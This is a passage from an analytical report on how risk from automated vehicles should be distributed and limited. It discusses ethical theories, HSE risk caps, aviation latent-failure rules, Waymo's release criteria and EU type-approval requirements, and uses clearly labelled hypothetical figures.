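### When everyone's risk falls, but unevenly

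Suppose that half the population uses automated cars and the other half doesn't. The numbers of deaths are invented.

| | Deaths among users | Deaths among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving today | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Design A | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Design B | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Design C | 0 | 54 | 54 |

Designs A and B both make everyone safer. A utilitarian who counts only deaths is indifferent between them. A contractualist would probably choose B. Moving from A to B would cause ten more deaths in the first group and ten fewer in the second, but under A the second group faces more than four times as much risk as the first, so its members have the stronger complaint.

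Berkey similarly argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that companies should program their cars to spread the risks of the road as equally as possible unless they have a morally compelling reason not to. Reducing the total harm is usually such a reason, so he would not sacrifice lives to make the risks more equal. He objects to cars that always put their occupants first, because wealthier people will probably buy automated cars before others can afford them, and such cars would push the remaining danger onto those who can't.

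Manufacturers could reply that even cars that favour their buyers might make everybody safer than today, so nobody has grounds to complain. Berkey agrees that such cars would be better than no automated cars at all. But he doubts that these are the only two options, because buyers who understood how safe the cars were should also be willing to buy ones that don't favour them. A contractualist can therefore argue that people outside the car have grounds to complain about a design that favours buyers, even though it has reduced the risk to them, because the company could have built one that doesn't.

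Putting occupants first can also raise the total harm. In one of Berkey's cases, an automated car on a cliffside road meets a bus in the car's lane. If the car continues, the bus driver, who is carrying 30 passengers, will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 percent chance of going over the cliff. If the car steers into the rock wall instead, its only occupant has a 10 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is about 28 if the car continues and less than one if it hits the wall, so a utilitarian would, like Berkey, reject a car that puts its occupant first.

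### When one group's risk rises

Design C has the lowest total harm, so a utilitarian would pick it, but a contractualist would probably reject it because people who don't use the cars would be in more danger than if nobody had built the cars.

Goodall's example is harder to judge, because most people both walk and ride in cars. If the figures were annual totals for the United States, which has about 340 million people, the average person's risk of dying would fall by about three in a million as a car occupant and rise by about 0.3 in a million as a pedestrian. Someone who rode an average amount would be worse off only if they walked more than ten times as much as average. The strongest complaint would come from people who walk a lot and seldom ride. That group is easy to identify in Koopman's example of robotaxis that triple the risk to pedestrians, because he supposes the passengers are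 affluent and the pedestrians are not.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a way to test such cases, which *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) applies to automated vehicles. He distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. His questions include whether the exposed people share in the benefit, have a say in the decision and know what the risk is. For a pedestrian who never uses robotaxis, the answer to all three might be no. Menon and Alexander add that the manufacturer takes over nearly all the driving decisions without being exposed to the danger those decisions create.

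Berkey thinks pedestrians and cyclists may be owed more than equal treatment. Pedestrians put hardly anybody at risk, while people who choose to travel by car endanger others, so it seems fair for car occupants to bear more of the risk. On this view, it could be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants.

The German ethics commission of 2017 took a similar position on unavoidable crashes. According to Koopman and Widen, its ninth rule forbids offsetting one life against another or shifting harm onto people who don't directly benefit from the automation. The commission left some room for designs that reduce the number of innocent people hurt. It also made a positive risk balance a condition for licensing. The two rules are compatible because comparing total harm is part of the regulator's licensing decision, while the ban on comparing lives applies to the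 car's response in a crash. Neither rule clearly covers a fleet that kills more pedestrians by mistake while killing fewer people overall.

The first recommendation of the European Commission's 2020 report on the ethics of automated vehicles is that no category of road user should end up at greater risk of harm, even if net harm falls. The fifth is that cars should behave in ways that reduce existing inequalities in risk. The first recommendation would rule out both Goodall's fleet and Koopman's. But someone has to decide what counts as a category, because if the categories are narrow enough, almost any change to traffic will make one worse off.

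Even Koopman's fleet is surprisingly hard to reject on risk alone. It would kill 10,000 of about 55 million American schoolchildren a year, or one in 5,500, compared with one in 8,500 Americans killed on the roads today. Today's children would have a strong complaint, since they would bear all the danger while adults were safe. But people spend only about 13 years at school, so a child born into that world would have about a quarter of today's lifetime chance of dying on the road. If the example still seems outrageous, that must be largely because the cars were speeding and running red lights.

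### When the car does what would be negligent in a person

In another example from Koopman and Widen, a fleet cuts pedestrian deaths by 90 percent, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. At present death rates, the fleet would kill about 750 pedestrians a year. Pedestrians as a group would still be far better off than they are now, so they could object only to the cars' conduct, not to a transfer of risk onto them.

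Both theories would still require the company to fix the pattern. A utilitarian would keep the fleet but make it stop at stop signs, since that would save up to 750 lives and add only a few seconds to each journey. A contractualist would add that the company couldn't justify to pedestrians its failure to do so.

The theories could diverge if obeying the law caused more deaths than it prevented. Suppose full stops saved those 750 pedestrians but led to 800 deaths in rear-end crashes. A utilitarian would let the cars roll through, but a contractualist might not, because a pedestrian steps into the road relying on drivers to stop. Koopman and Widen answer that a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it instead of breaking it. If the law changed, pedestrians would at least know what to expect.

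Courts don't weigh lives saved elsewhere when they decide whether a driver was at fault. In US law, *negligence* means failing to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same circumstances. Breaking a traffic law without an excuse is usually enough to make a driver negligent. Koopman and Widen give the example of somebody who drives perfectly for 40 years and then causes a crash by running a red light while drunk. The good record may reduce the penalty, but it doesn't affect guilt.

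This fits the purposes of tort and criminal law. Tort law settles what one person owes another for an injury, and the lives a driver has saved do not compensate the person they injured. Criminal law would deter people less if good behaviour earned them credit towards a later offence. Koopman and Widen conclude that a computer driver that halves the death rate should still answer for a negligent crash, unless legislators decide otherwise.

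It isn't clear who would be held responsible for the harm. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a reclining seat, as the manufacturer has encouraged. The police arrest the owner, but Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer responsible and judge it by the standard a human driver would have to meet. The German commission preferred product liability, under which the injured person would claim for a defective product. Koopman and Widen would still allow such claims but think an ordinary negligence claim would be quicker and cheaper for routine crashes.

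A company could pay damages for every negligent death its fleet causes and still run a fleet that saves lives overall, so liability for single crashes doesn't determine whether the fleet should operate. Courts are right to ignore the fleet's overall record when they decide a victim's claim, but a regulator deciding whether to withdraw the fleet has to consider it, because people would then encounter human drivers instead.

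There is also reason to be stricter with the company than with a human driver, who may run a red light in a moment of inattention. Menon and Alexander note that engineers decide how a car will behave long before any crash and without time pressure, so people can reasonably expect better decisions from them. After the first few incidents, the company also knows about the fault, and each further incident results partly from its decision to keep the cars running unchanged.

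### What surveys show

Surveys give some support to people who judge by totals. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) describes the two best-known studies. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) asked people about cars that could save pedestrians only by sacrificing their own passengers. People approved of the sacrifice more strongly when it would save more pedestrians, but they were much less willing to buy such a car. The Moral Machine experiment (2018) collected almost 40 million judgements on unavoidable crashes from people around the world. Respondents strongly preferred to save more people over fewer, but also younger people over older ones, which a count of deaths would not capture.

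Both studies told people exactly who would die, which no car could know. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) instead asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how cars should distribute risk in everyday manoeuvres. Most weighed the severity of a possible accident as well as its probability, and the countries hardly differed. The conflict between what people approved of and what they wanted for themselves disappeared. People did not give cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability called for in any of the countries.

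Weighing probability and severity together is close to minimising expected harm. The result for cyclists also counts against Berkey's suggestion that cyclists may be owed extra protection, at least as a description of what most people want. But the survey tested only how people would share out risk between road users. Someone who would accept a little more risk for a cyclist to lower the total might still reject a car that runs red lights.

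Krügel also surveyed people on how cars should behave after a collision. They strongly preferred cars that can detect a collision and respond appropriately, and said they would pay for the technology. This suggests that they care about more than how often cars crash, though they may also want the technology because a proper response can prevent further injury.

Krügel reports that critics of such surveys say most respondents have little experience of automated cars and that a preference isn't an argument. A majority could also hold a racist preference, which would be no basis for programming a car. Krügel replies that citizens use the roads, so they should have a say in which risks are acceptable. That justifies consulting them, but it doesn't make the majority right about a risk that falls mainly on a minority.

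### When a vivid case costs lives

The Drive's *Waiting for Perfect Self-Driving Cars Will Cost Lives, Researchers Argue* observes that tens of thousands of people die in ordinary crashes each year, yet none of those crashes gets nearly as much attention as a minor collision involving a self-driving car. If regulators respond to the crashes that get the most attention, they may suspend a fleet that prevents injuries and leave people with human drivers, who are more dangerous.

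How much a bad pattern should worry us depends on how good the evidence for a lower total is. In October 2023, Cruise lost its licence because one of its robotaxis had run over a pedestrian and dragged her several metres. Koopman and Widen report that robotaxi companies were each claiming perhaps one to three million miles at about that time. Human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.04 deaths in three million miles, so a fleet's record of no deaths over that distance was almost no evidence about its death rate. When the record is that short, one well-documented failure can be better evidence than the total.

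Waymo's record is now long enough to estimate the harm a suspension would cause. The company's own crash rates and mileage imply that if human drivers took over all its driving for a month, there would be nearly 50 more injury crashes, about three of them serious. A regulator who stops the whole fleet over incidents near school buses would have to justify the additional injuries.

The same calculation applies to Koopman's imaginary fleet, which kills 10,000 people a year while its engineers look for the fault. Human drivers would kill 40,000. If the engineers can eliminate the fault completely, taking the fleet off the road until then saves lives only if the repair takes less than a quarter of the time it would otherwise take. Keeping the cars out of school zones until the repair is ready would prevent nearly all the children's deaths and preserve nearly all the benefit elsewhere.

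## Which limits can be set alongside an aggregate target?

Alongside an aggregate target, a regulator or developer can limit the risk to any one person, the risk on any one journey and the harm to any one group, and can forbid some behaviour outright. Regulators of industry and aviation adopted some of these limits without automated cars in mind.

### A cap on any one person's risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates the risks that work creates for employees and the public. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how the agency combines two principles. Under the equity principle, everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, which in practice usually means a limit on the risk to any individual. Under the utility principle, regulators compare the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents.

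HSE argues that the equity principle, used alone, can lead regulators to plan for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality, while the utility principle alone sets no upper limit on the risk to one person. It therefore treats a risk above the cap as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Below the cap, it bases decisions largely on costs and benefits.

The cap is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. A separate limit covers disasters. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if engineers expect it more often than once in 5,000 years.

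Two hypothetical chemical plants show why HSE needs both limits. The first has 10,000 neighbours and, on average, one accident every 2,000 years, which kills 50 of them at random. Each neighbour's risk is 1 in 400,000 per year, far below the cap, but the accident is two and a half times as frequent as the disaster limit allows. The second plant endangers only one person, who has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being killed by it each year. That risk is twice the cap, even though the plant causes less than a hundredth of the first plant's expected deaths.

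A cap of this kind would not prevent most risk transfer on the roads. Koopman's hypothetical robotaxis, which triple the risk to pedestrians, would kill about 22,500 pedestrians a year, or 1 in 15,000 Americans. That average risk is within HSE's cap for the public, and only people who walked more than one and a half times as much as average would exceed it. To protect pedestrians as a group, a regulator would have to compare their risk with what it was before the robotaxis were introduced.

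HSE acknowledges that its caps "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. One of its examples is domestic gas, which in the late 1990s killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain per year, below the one in a million that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still took action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, who were often young. Even if all the deaths had occurred among 1 percent of the population, each of those people would have faced a risk of about 1 in 15,000, which is within the cap. HSE was responding to an unfair pattern that it could not have found by checking the average or the cap.

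HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, combined individual and societal risk in one test for major chemical sites. Inspectors could accept established good practice as sufficient if the risk to society was broadly acceptable and no individual or group faced a relatively high risk that the operator could reasonably reduce. But HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, so individuals had stronger protection than society as a whole. A positive risk balance, by contrast, limits total risk without guaranteeing any individual a limit on their own risk.

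The consultants Burnup and Smith say that industry widely uses HSE's 2001 boundaries, which are clear on individual risk but only offer guidance on societal risk. HSE describes all the figures as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense.

### The risk on one particular flight

A fleet with a low average risk can include a few flights that are far more dangerous than the rest. Aviation engineers call the risk on a particular flight, given the aeroplane's actual condition, the *specific risk*. A *latent failure*, one that nobody detects when it happens, can make this risk high.

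Suppose an aeroplane's control system has a main channel that fails once every 100,000 hours and a backup that can fail without warning. Mechanics test the backup every 1,000 hours, and on average it is out of action one ten-thousandth of the time. Losing both channels would be catastrophic.

**Average risk = 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per hour**

**Risk while the backup is broken = 10⁻⁵ per hour**

The average risk is exactly at aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, but people on an aeroplane with a broken backup face 10,000 times that risk. If mechanics tested the backup twice as often, fewer flights would take off with it broken and the average would halve, but the danger on those flights would stay the same. To reduce that danger, engineers would need a more reliable main channel or a second backup.

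Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect in September 2024, manufacturers seeking approval for a new type of airliner must separately limit the likelihood of a catastrophe caused by two failures, either of which could remain latent for more than one flight. The aeroplane's airworthiness limitations must also include the inspections required by the manufacturer's safety analysis. The FAA says its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane in which a latent failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophic accident.

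Regulators took a long time to agree on this additional limit. Several working groups had recommended inconsistent criteria for latent failures, so in 2006 the FAA asked for a common set. It received one in 2010, and Europe's regulator adopted it in 2020.

A driverless fleet has the same problem when one car has a misaligned sensor or a failed backup brake. The fleet's crash rate will barely change, but that car may be unfit to drive. A limit on the risk of each journey would require the car either to detect the fault and stay parked or to be safe enough to drive despite it.

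### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose making limits like these part of the definition of safety. A system would be acceptably safe only if its safety case showed that it met every *safety constraint*, meaning every limit that stakeholders' requirements place on its risk or other aspects of the system. Positive risk balance would become one constraint among several, and doing very well on one constraint could not make up for breaching another.

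They list several kinds of constraint. The examples below are illustrative, apart from the rule about fire engines, which is theirs.

| Kind of constraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining hazard that society would judge unacceptable |
| Positive risk balance | Fewer serious injuries per mile than comparable human driving |
| Limit on an individual risk | A maximum rate of collisions with pedestrians |
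| Limit on net risk | A maximum for the expected harm from all events |
| Exposure limit for a pattern of risk | A ceiling on test miles in a poor district |
| Limit that is hard to trace to a risk | Leaving the traffic lane for a fire engine with its siren on, whatever the car's estimate of the collision risk |

The fire-engine rule shows a practical advantage of constraints. A car's designers can follow a simple rule about moving out of the way, and regulators can test whether the car does so, even though the designers can't analyse every effect a stopped vehicle might have on a city's emergency services. Koopman and Widen also suggest that a robotaxi should avoid a road where another has just got stuck.

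The exposure limit addresses the concentration of risk in particular neighborhoods. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, though they note that the Tenderloin is among the busiest places in the country for emergency crews. Incidents might therefore be concentrated there even if companies spread their cars evenly across the city. A ceiling on test miles would reduce residents' exposure even before anyone establishes the cause.

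The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough in every required respect, as opposed to the one that scores highest on a single scale. Applied to software releases, the difference is:

**Optimising: choose the release with the lowest R**

**Satisficing: accept any release with R ≤ L and Hₖ ≤ Lₖ for every group *k***

Here R is the total expected harm and L is its limit. Hₖ is the harm to group *k* and Lₖ is that group's limit. Using a weighted total is still a form of optimising, because one group's gain can offset another's loss.

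Satisficing on its own doesn't determine which of several acceptable releases to choose, and a developer could stop improving once its cars passed. Koopman and Widen describe safety as an optimisation problem with constraints, which allows a better rule. A developer can discard every release that breaches a limit, then pick the one with the lowest total harm from the rest.

In one example, a system halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. A limit on pedestrian deaths would rule out this system, even though it saves lives overall.

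### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo also looks at more than the total before it approves new software, but it weighs the results instead of requiring a pass on each. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria and label only some as aggregate, so the last column sorts the criteria by what each one examines.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Level |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Each cause of a hazard, by its probability and worst plausible severity | Event |
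| Cybersecurity | Each weakness an attacker could exploit | Event |
| Verification and validation | Each requirement, and the risk from any without a passing test | Event |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by other road users, with grades for groups of scenarios | Both |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark | Aggregate |
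| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Aggregate |
| Rules of the road | Scenario tests, violation rates and a sample of single events | Both |
| Vulnerable road users | Overall performance near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, plus notable events | Both |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios likely to cause serious injury | Both |
| Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug, by its worst plausible outcome | Event |
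| Risk management | Each risk that remains above "very low" | Event |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service | Event |

Predicted collision risk is the only criterion that comes close to estimating the total harm from crashes. The criterion for vulnerable road users could reveal risk transfer, and the one for impeded progress covers blocked traffic. Waymo also considers how quickly its engineers are discovering new high-severity scenarios, as a sign of how many are missing from its list.

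Waymo argues for using both aggregate and event-level evidence because no single method covers every source of risk with enough confidence. Favarò and colleagues also treat evidence from before a release as a prediction, which evidence collected afterwards can confirm or contradict.

The specialist in charge of each method proposes targets and reports how the new software compares with them. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether to approve the release. The company sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after the results are known. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as excluding dense fog or introducing the software gradually.

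Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, so a release can miss one target and still go ahead. Under Koopman and Widen's definition, the release could not go ahead if the missed target were a safety constraint.

The August 2025 software release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses presumably went through a review of this kind. If so, none of the event-level criteria caught a serious fault before the release reached most of the fleet. Waymo found the fault about a month later by monitoring cars in service. Adding criteria before release makes such a failure less likely, but in an open environment it can't replace looking for patterns afterwards.

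### Global and scenario-based criteria

Loba and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig, the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD, separate the levels more explicitly. Their vehicle safety argument contains *global* and *scenario-based* acceptance criteria. They developed it in a project on automated trucks that drive between logistics centres.

Engineers check the global criteria statistically, using the vehicle's overall performance regardless of scenario. For the scenario-based criteria, they estimate the risk in each known hazardous scenario and reduce it until it is tolerable. They also have to show with sufficient confidence that unknown scenarios won't cause a breach. For both kinds, engineers define the criteria according to stakeholders' expectations, show that the vehicle meets them and keep checking once it is on the road.

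This structure is closer to Koopman and Widen's than to Waymo's, because the argument depends on the vehicle meeting its specified risk thresholds. But Loba and colleagues leave for future work how the global and scenario-based criteria connect. Without that connection, a truck could meet every scenario limit and still exceed the global one. Engineers could prevent this by setting the scenario limits as shares of the global limit, as BMW's framework does.

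### Choosing between two releases

Suppose a developer has two candidate releases. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause 100 serious injuries, the expected numbers are:

| | Human drivers | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 26 | 16 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 24 | 44 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 60 |

Release A halves total harm but raises harm to pedestrians by 30 percent. Release B reduces total harm by only 40 percent but makes neither group worse off.

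| Rule | Result for A | Result for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Passes | Passes | Either |
| Lowest total | 50 | 60 | A |
| Lowest total, with each pedestrian's injury counted three times | 102 | 92 | B |
| HSE's cap on individual risk, then lowest total | Passes | Passes | A |
| No group worse off, then lowest total | Fails | Passes | B |
| Waymo's twelve criteria | A matter of judgement | A matter of judgement | Unclear |

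The weighted rule switches from A to B when a pedestrian's injury counts more than twice as much as anyone else's. HSE's cap doesn't rule out A, because even if pedestrian deaths rose by 30 percent across the United States, the average person's risk of dying as a pedestrian would go from about 1 in 45,000 a year to 1 in 35,000, well within the cap for the public.

Waymo's criterion for vulnerable road users would probably flag the rise in A. The published criteria don't determine whether the safety board would then reject the release, restrict it or accept it because of its excellent total. Loba and colleagues' approach doesn't determine the decision either. If the limit were 60 injuries, both releases would meet a global criterion of halving or nearly halving harm, so the choice would depend on the limits for pedestrian scenarios.

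Under Koopman and Widen's definition, B is preferable only if somebody has included a constraint on harm to pedestrians. If positive risk balance were the only constraint, both releases would be acceptable. The definition doesn't allow one limit to be breached to meet another, but how much protection it provides depends on which limits people choose.

### What a limit can cost

Choosing B over A means ten more serious injuries. Pedestrians suffer ten fewer, and everyone else suffers 20 more. People who judge by the total will object that the rule leaves ten more people injured for the sake of fairness.

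Rejecting A leads to many more injuries if B doesn't exist, because human drivers then stay on the road and 100 people are injured instead of 50. The decision spares six pedestrians but allows 56 more injuries among everyone else. A weighted total would support it only if a pedestrian's injury counted more than nine times as much as anyone else's. An absolute rule against making any group worse off is hard to defend here, particularly if most pedestrians also travel by car and benefit from the safer cars.

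Often, though, the developer can do something other than accept or reject A. Suppose the harm divides between day and night like this:

| | Human drivers | Release A |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians by day | 12 | 8 |
| Pedestrians at night | 8 | 18 |
| Everyone else by day | 60 | 16 |
| Everyone else at night | 20 | 8 |

Release A is dangerous to pedestrians only at night. If the developer restricts it to daytime and people drive at night, there will be 52 total injuries, 16 of them to pedestrians. No group is worse off, and the total is only two higher than with A running all the time and still lower than with B. The limit on harm to pedestrians gives the developer a reason to look for this option, which a comparison of totals alone would not.

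HSE allows an activity above its cap to continue if there are exceptional reasons for keeping it. Such exceptions reduce the harm when a limit produces an absurd result, but they also give a company something to argue for whenever the limit is inconvenient. It would help to require the company to state publicly which limit it wants to exceed, by how much and for how long.

The effect of a limit also depends on who has to prove what. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 94 injury crashes involving pedestrians over its 271 million miles. Against that baseline, a fleet with A's 30 percent increase would have to drive about 220 million miles before a test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm had an 80 percent chance of showing that the fleet was worse than human drivers. At Waymo's current pace, this would take more than a year.

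B would need even more miles, about 410 million or more than two years of driving, to have the same chance of showing that its 20 percent reduction was real. If regulators allow a release until somebody proves that it harms pedestrians, A could run for a year or more. Requiring crash data to prove that a release doesn't harm them would keep B off the road too. In practice, a developer would have to rely on simulation, near misses and tests of particular scenarios, and the limit would be only as reliable as that evidence.

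### Who chooses the groups and the limits?

How a developer groups road users can change whether a release passes. Suppose 20 of the 80 people in the "everyone else" row under human driving are cyclists and motorcyclists, and release A reduces their injuries to eight. If the developer combines them with pedestrians into one group of vulnerable road users, the group's total falls from 40 to 34. Release A now passes, although pedestrian injuries still rise from 20 to 26. Waymo's criterion uses a similar combined group, though Waymo also analyses clusters of events and how often its cars meet vulnerable road users.

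If the groups are very narrow, almost any release would fail, partly because some groups would look worse by chance. A sensible list might include groups that are easy to recognise and have little say in the risk they face, such as pedestrians, children near schools and road workers. Choosing the groups is a judgement about fairness as much as statistics, so a developer shouldn't make it alone.

The baseline also matters. Release B is better for pedestrians than human drivers are, but it might be worse than the software it replaces. If the previous release had caused only 12 pedestrian injuries, B would increase that number by a third and still pass. Waymo compares predicted crashes with those of earlier releases as well as with a human benchmark, which would help reveal such a decline.

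HSE says its boundaries came from deliberation and negotiation with the people involved. Its limit for accidents with 50 deaths is based on the risk from industrial sites on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed that risk, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. The limit therefore reflects a political decision, and HSE warns against applying it to very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

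Koopman and Widen's definition requires somebody to identify everyone a loss could affect. They criticise an industry white paper whose definition of acceptable risk seems to give developers too much influence. A US military standard instead leaves the decision about acceptable risk to a designated authority. This makes clear who is answerable but gives the people at risk no say in the decision.

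### Checking a judgement from outside

Waymo doesn't publish the targets for its twelve criteria, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular release missed one, though they can read how the safety board reaches a decision. Another board could look at the same twelve reports and decide differently without breaking any published rule. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of which measures can be used to add up the remaining risk.

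At Waymo, the team that documents and challenges the process is separate from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. These checks can catch careless reasoning, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to release the software.

Unclear acceptance criteria are also a problem elsewhere in the industry. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with one specialist at each of nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. The specialists used requirements, crash avoidance, scenario coverage and accumulated mileage to decide when they had tested enough. Two said they relied partly on experience when the boundary was unclear, and two said time and resources influenced how much they tested.

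One interviewee, the managing director of a small Japanese company, treated prescribed certification scenarios as a minimum and comparison with human driving statistics as a higher standard. This resembles setting scenario limits alongside an aggregate target. Another interviewee, who organised the evidence in a formal safety argument, still found it difficult to decide what "safe enough" should mean at the top of that argument. None of the nine interviewees reported a generally effective solution.

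Nine interviews can't establish how common these problems are, and the researchers found seven of the participants through existing contacts. The study also concerns testing in general and doesn't compare fixed limits with overall judgement. Still, it gives a reason to prefer some fixed limits. If deadlines and budgets can affect how much evidence a team collects, they can also affect how generously the team interprets it, and a limit set in advance leaves less room for generous interpretation.

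A company can design its tests around fixed limits and neglect whatever they leave out. A developer could therefore use fixed limits for a few named groups and traffic rules, and judgement for everything else. If it published its targets before each release, then reported which ones the software missed and why the board approved it anyway, outsiders could check the board's judgement without making the decision themselves. Waymo already sets its targets in advance, so it would mainly have to disclose them.

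## What do approval rules in the EU, the UK and the UN ask for?

EU law requires a manufacturer to show that an automated vehicle is no more dangerous than a manually driven one, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The newest United Nations rules compare the vehicle with a competent and careful human driver and let manufacturers explain how they make the comparison. Britain has adopted a similar standard. In the EU and UN systems, an authority can examine a vehicle before it goes into service, whereas the US defect standard applies mainly to vehicles already on the road.

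### The EU's limit on total risk

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the *type-approval* of fully automated vehicles. Type-approval is the official decision that a type of vehicle meets EU rules. The regulation covers vehicles that drive within a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. It defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The risk from a vehicle exactly as dangerous as a manually driven one would therefore not count as unreasonable, but the vehicle would not achieve the positive risk balance that the German ethics commission described.

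Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but they must take into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

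Because the figure is per hour, it is stricter per kilometre for faster vehicles. A shuttle averaging 15 km/h could cause 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres and still meet it, while a lorry averaging 80 km/h could cause only 1.25.

No manufacturer could prove from a crash record before approval that it met this figure, because the zero-event rule would require about 30 million hours without a death. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the 2022 rules, notes that the small-series scheme allows only 1,500 registrations of each type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran 16 hours a day, they would take nearly three and a half years to accumulate 30 million hours. If their death rate were exactly at the limit, they would be expected to cause slightly less than one death a year.

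The EU definition could also allow a risk subsidy. It compares the automated vehicle with a manually driven one but doesn't require the two to have the same safety equipment. If a manufacturer used accident data for all vehicles on the road, the automated vehicle's better emergency braking could hide harm added by the automated driver. An authority could object that the manufacturer also has to consider the state of the art, which would favour comparison with a new, well-equipped vehicle.

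### The EU's limit on each scenario

Besides the overall target, the European Commission requires the manufacturer to show that the automated system will not increase risk compared with manual driving "for each of the safety relevant scenarios". The word "and" joins the two requirements, so a low total doesn't make up for a dangerous scenario. The fleet in the invented table of driving conditions would meet the overall target, with 43 percent less harm than human drivers, but fail the scenario requirement, because it was three times as dangerous near stopped school buses.

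Under ISO 26262, splitting a situation into smaller ones can lower its exposure rating and therefore its integrity level. Under the EU rule, splitting gives the manufacturer more comparisons to pass, because it compares the vehicle with manual driving in each scenario. A manufacturer that wanted an easier assessment would instead merge a scenario where the vehicle performs badly with ones where it performs well. The authority therefore has to check for scenarios that are too broad, as well as for missing ones.

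The scenario rule protects pedestrians and other groups somewhat, but less than a limit for each group would. In the example of two candidate software releases, release A more than doubled injuries to pedestrians at night. If "pedestrian crossing at night" is a separate scenario, A fails. But if the manufacturer assesses only "turning at a junction", fewer injuries to car occupants could offset more injuries to pedestrians, because the rule refers to the risk to occupants and other road users without clearly requiring a separate result for each.

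The regulation also forbids a vehicle in an emergency to weigh lives by personal characteristics or to prioritize the protection of people inside it over that of people outside. This rules out a car that always puts its occupants first, the kind of design Berkey objects to. But the rule concerns how a vehicle chooses between dangers, so a vehicle that injures more pedestrians because it often fails to detect them could still comply.

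The scenario criterion is even harder to prove than the total, because each scenario accounts for only a fraction of the miles driven. Manufacturers therefore have to rely heavily on simulation. The regulation requires them to show that their simulations are credible, and it doesn't allow approval based on simulation alone.

### What the tests cover

The regulation sets numerical requirements for common dangers. On urban and rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. In another test, it must not brake hard for an object it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

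Some of the situations that caused trouble in the United States are on the list of tests, and others are not.

| Repeated failure in the United States | Specific EU test? | Other EU requirement that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Entering construction zones | Yes, with signs, cones and access restrictions | Detect and respond to road works |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Yes, with a stop ordered by an officer | Interact safely with police |
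| Passing stopped school buses | No | Obey the traffic rules of the country |
| Driving into flood water | No | Handle reasonably foreseeable critical situations |
| Blocking or hitting emergency vehicles | No | Detect and respond to emergency vehicles |

The manufacturer has to add scenarios for reasonably foreseeable dangers that aren't on the list. The authority can request further tests, and it chooses the combinations of speed, obstacle and road layout. This makes it harder to design a vehicle that passes only the published tests.

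A short test will still miss most rare failures. Suppose a vehicle wrongly passes a stopped bus once in 1,000 encounters. Ten test runs would have a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault, and the authority would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance. Tests are much more likely to reveal a fault when a particular arrangement, such as a misleading row of cones, makes the vehicle fail every time and the authority happens to choose that arrangement.

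A manufacturer can also depart from the listed scenario parameters if it documents its own safety measures and shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Since the law defines unreasonable risk by its overall level, a manufacturer might cite a low overall risk to justify a weaker limit in one scenario. But each scenario has its own criterion, which is a strong argument against allowing this.

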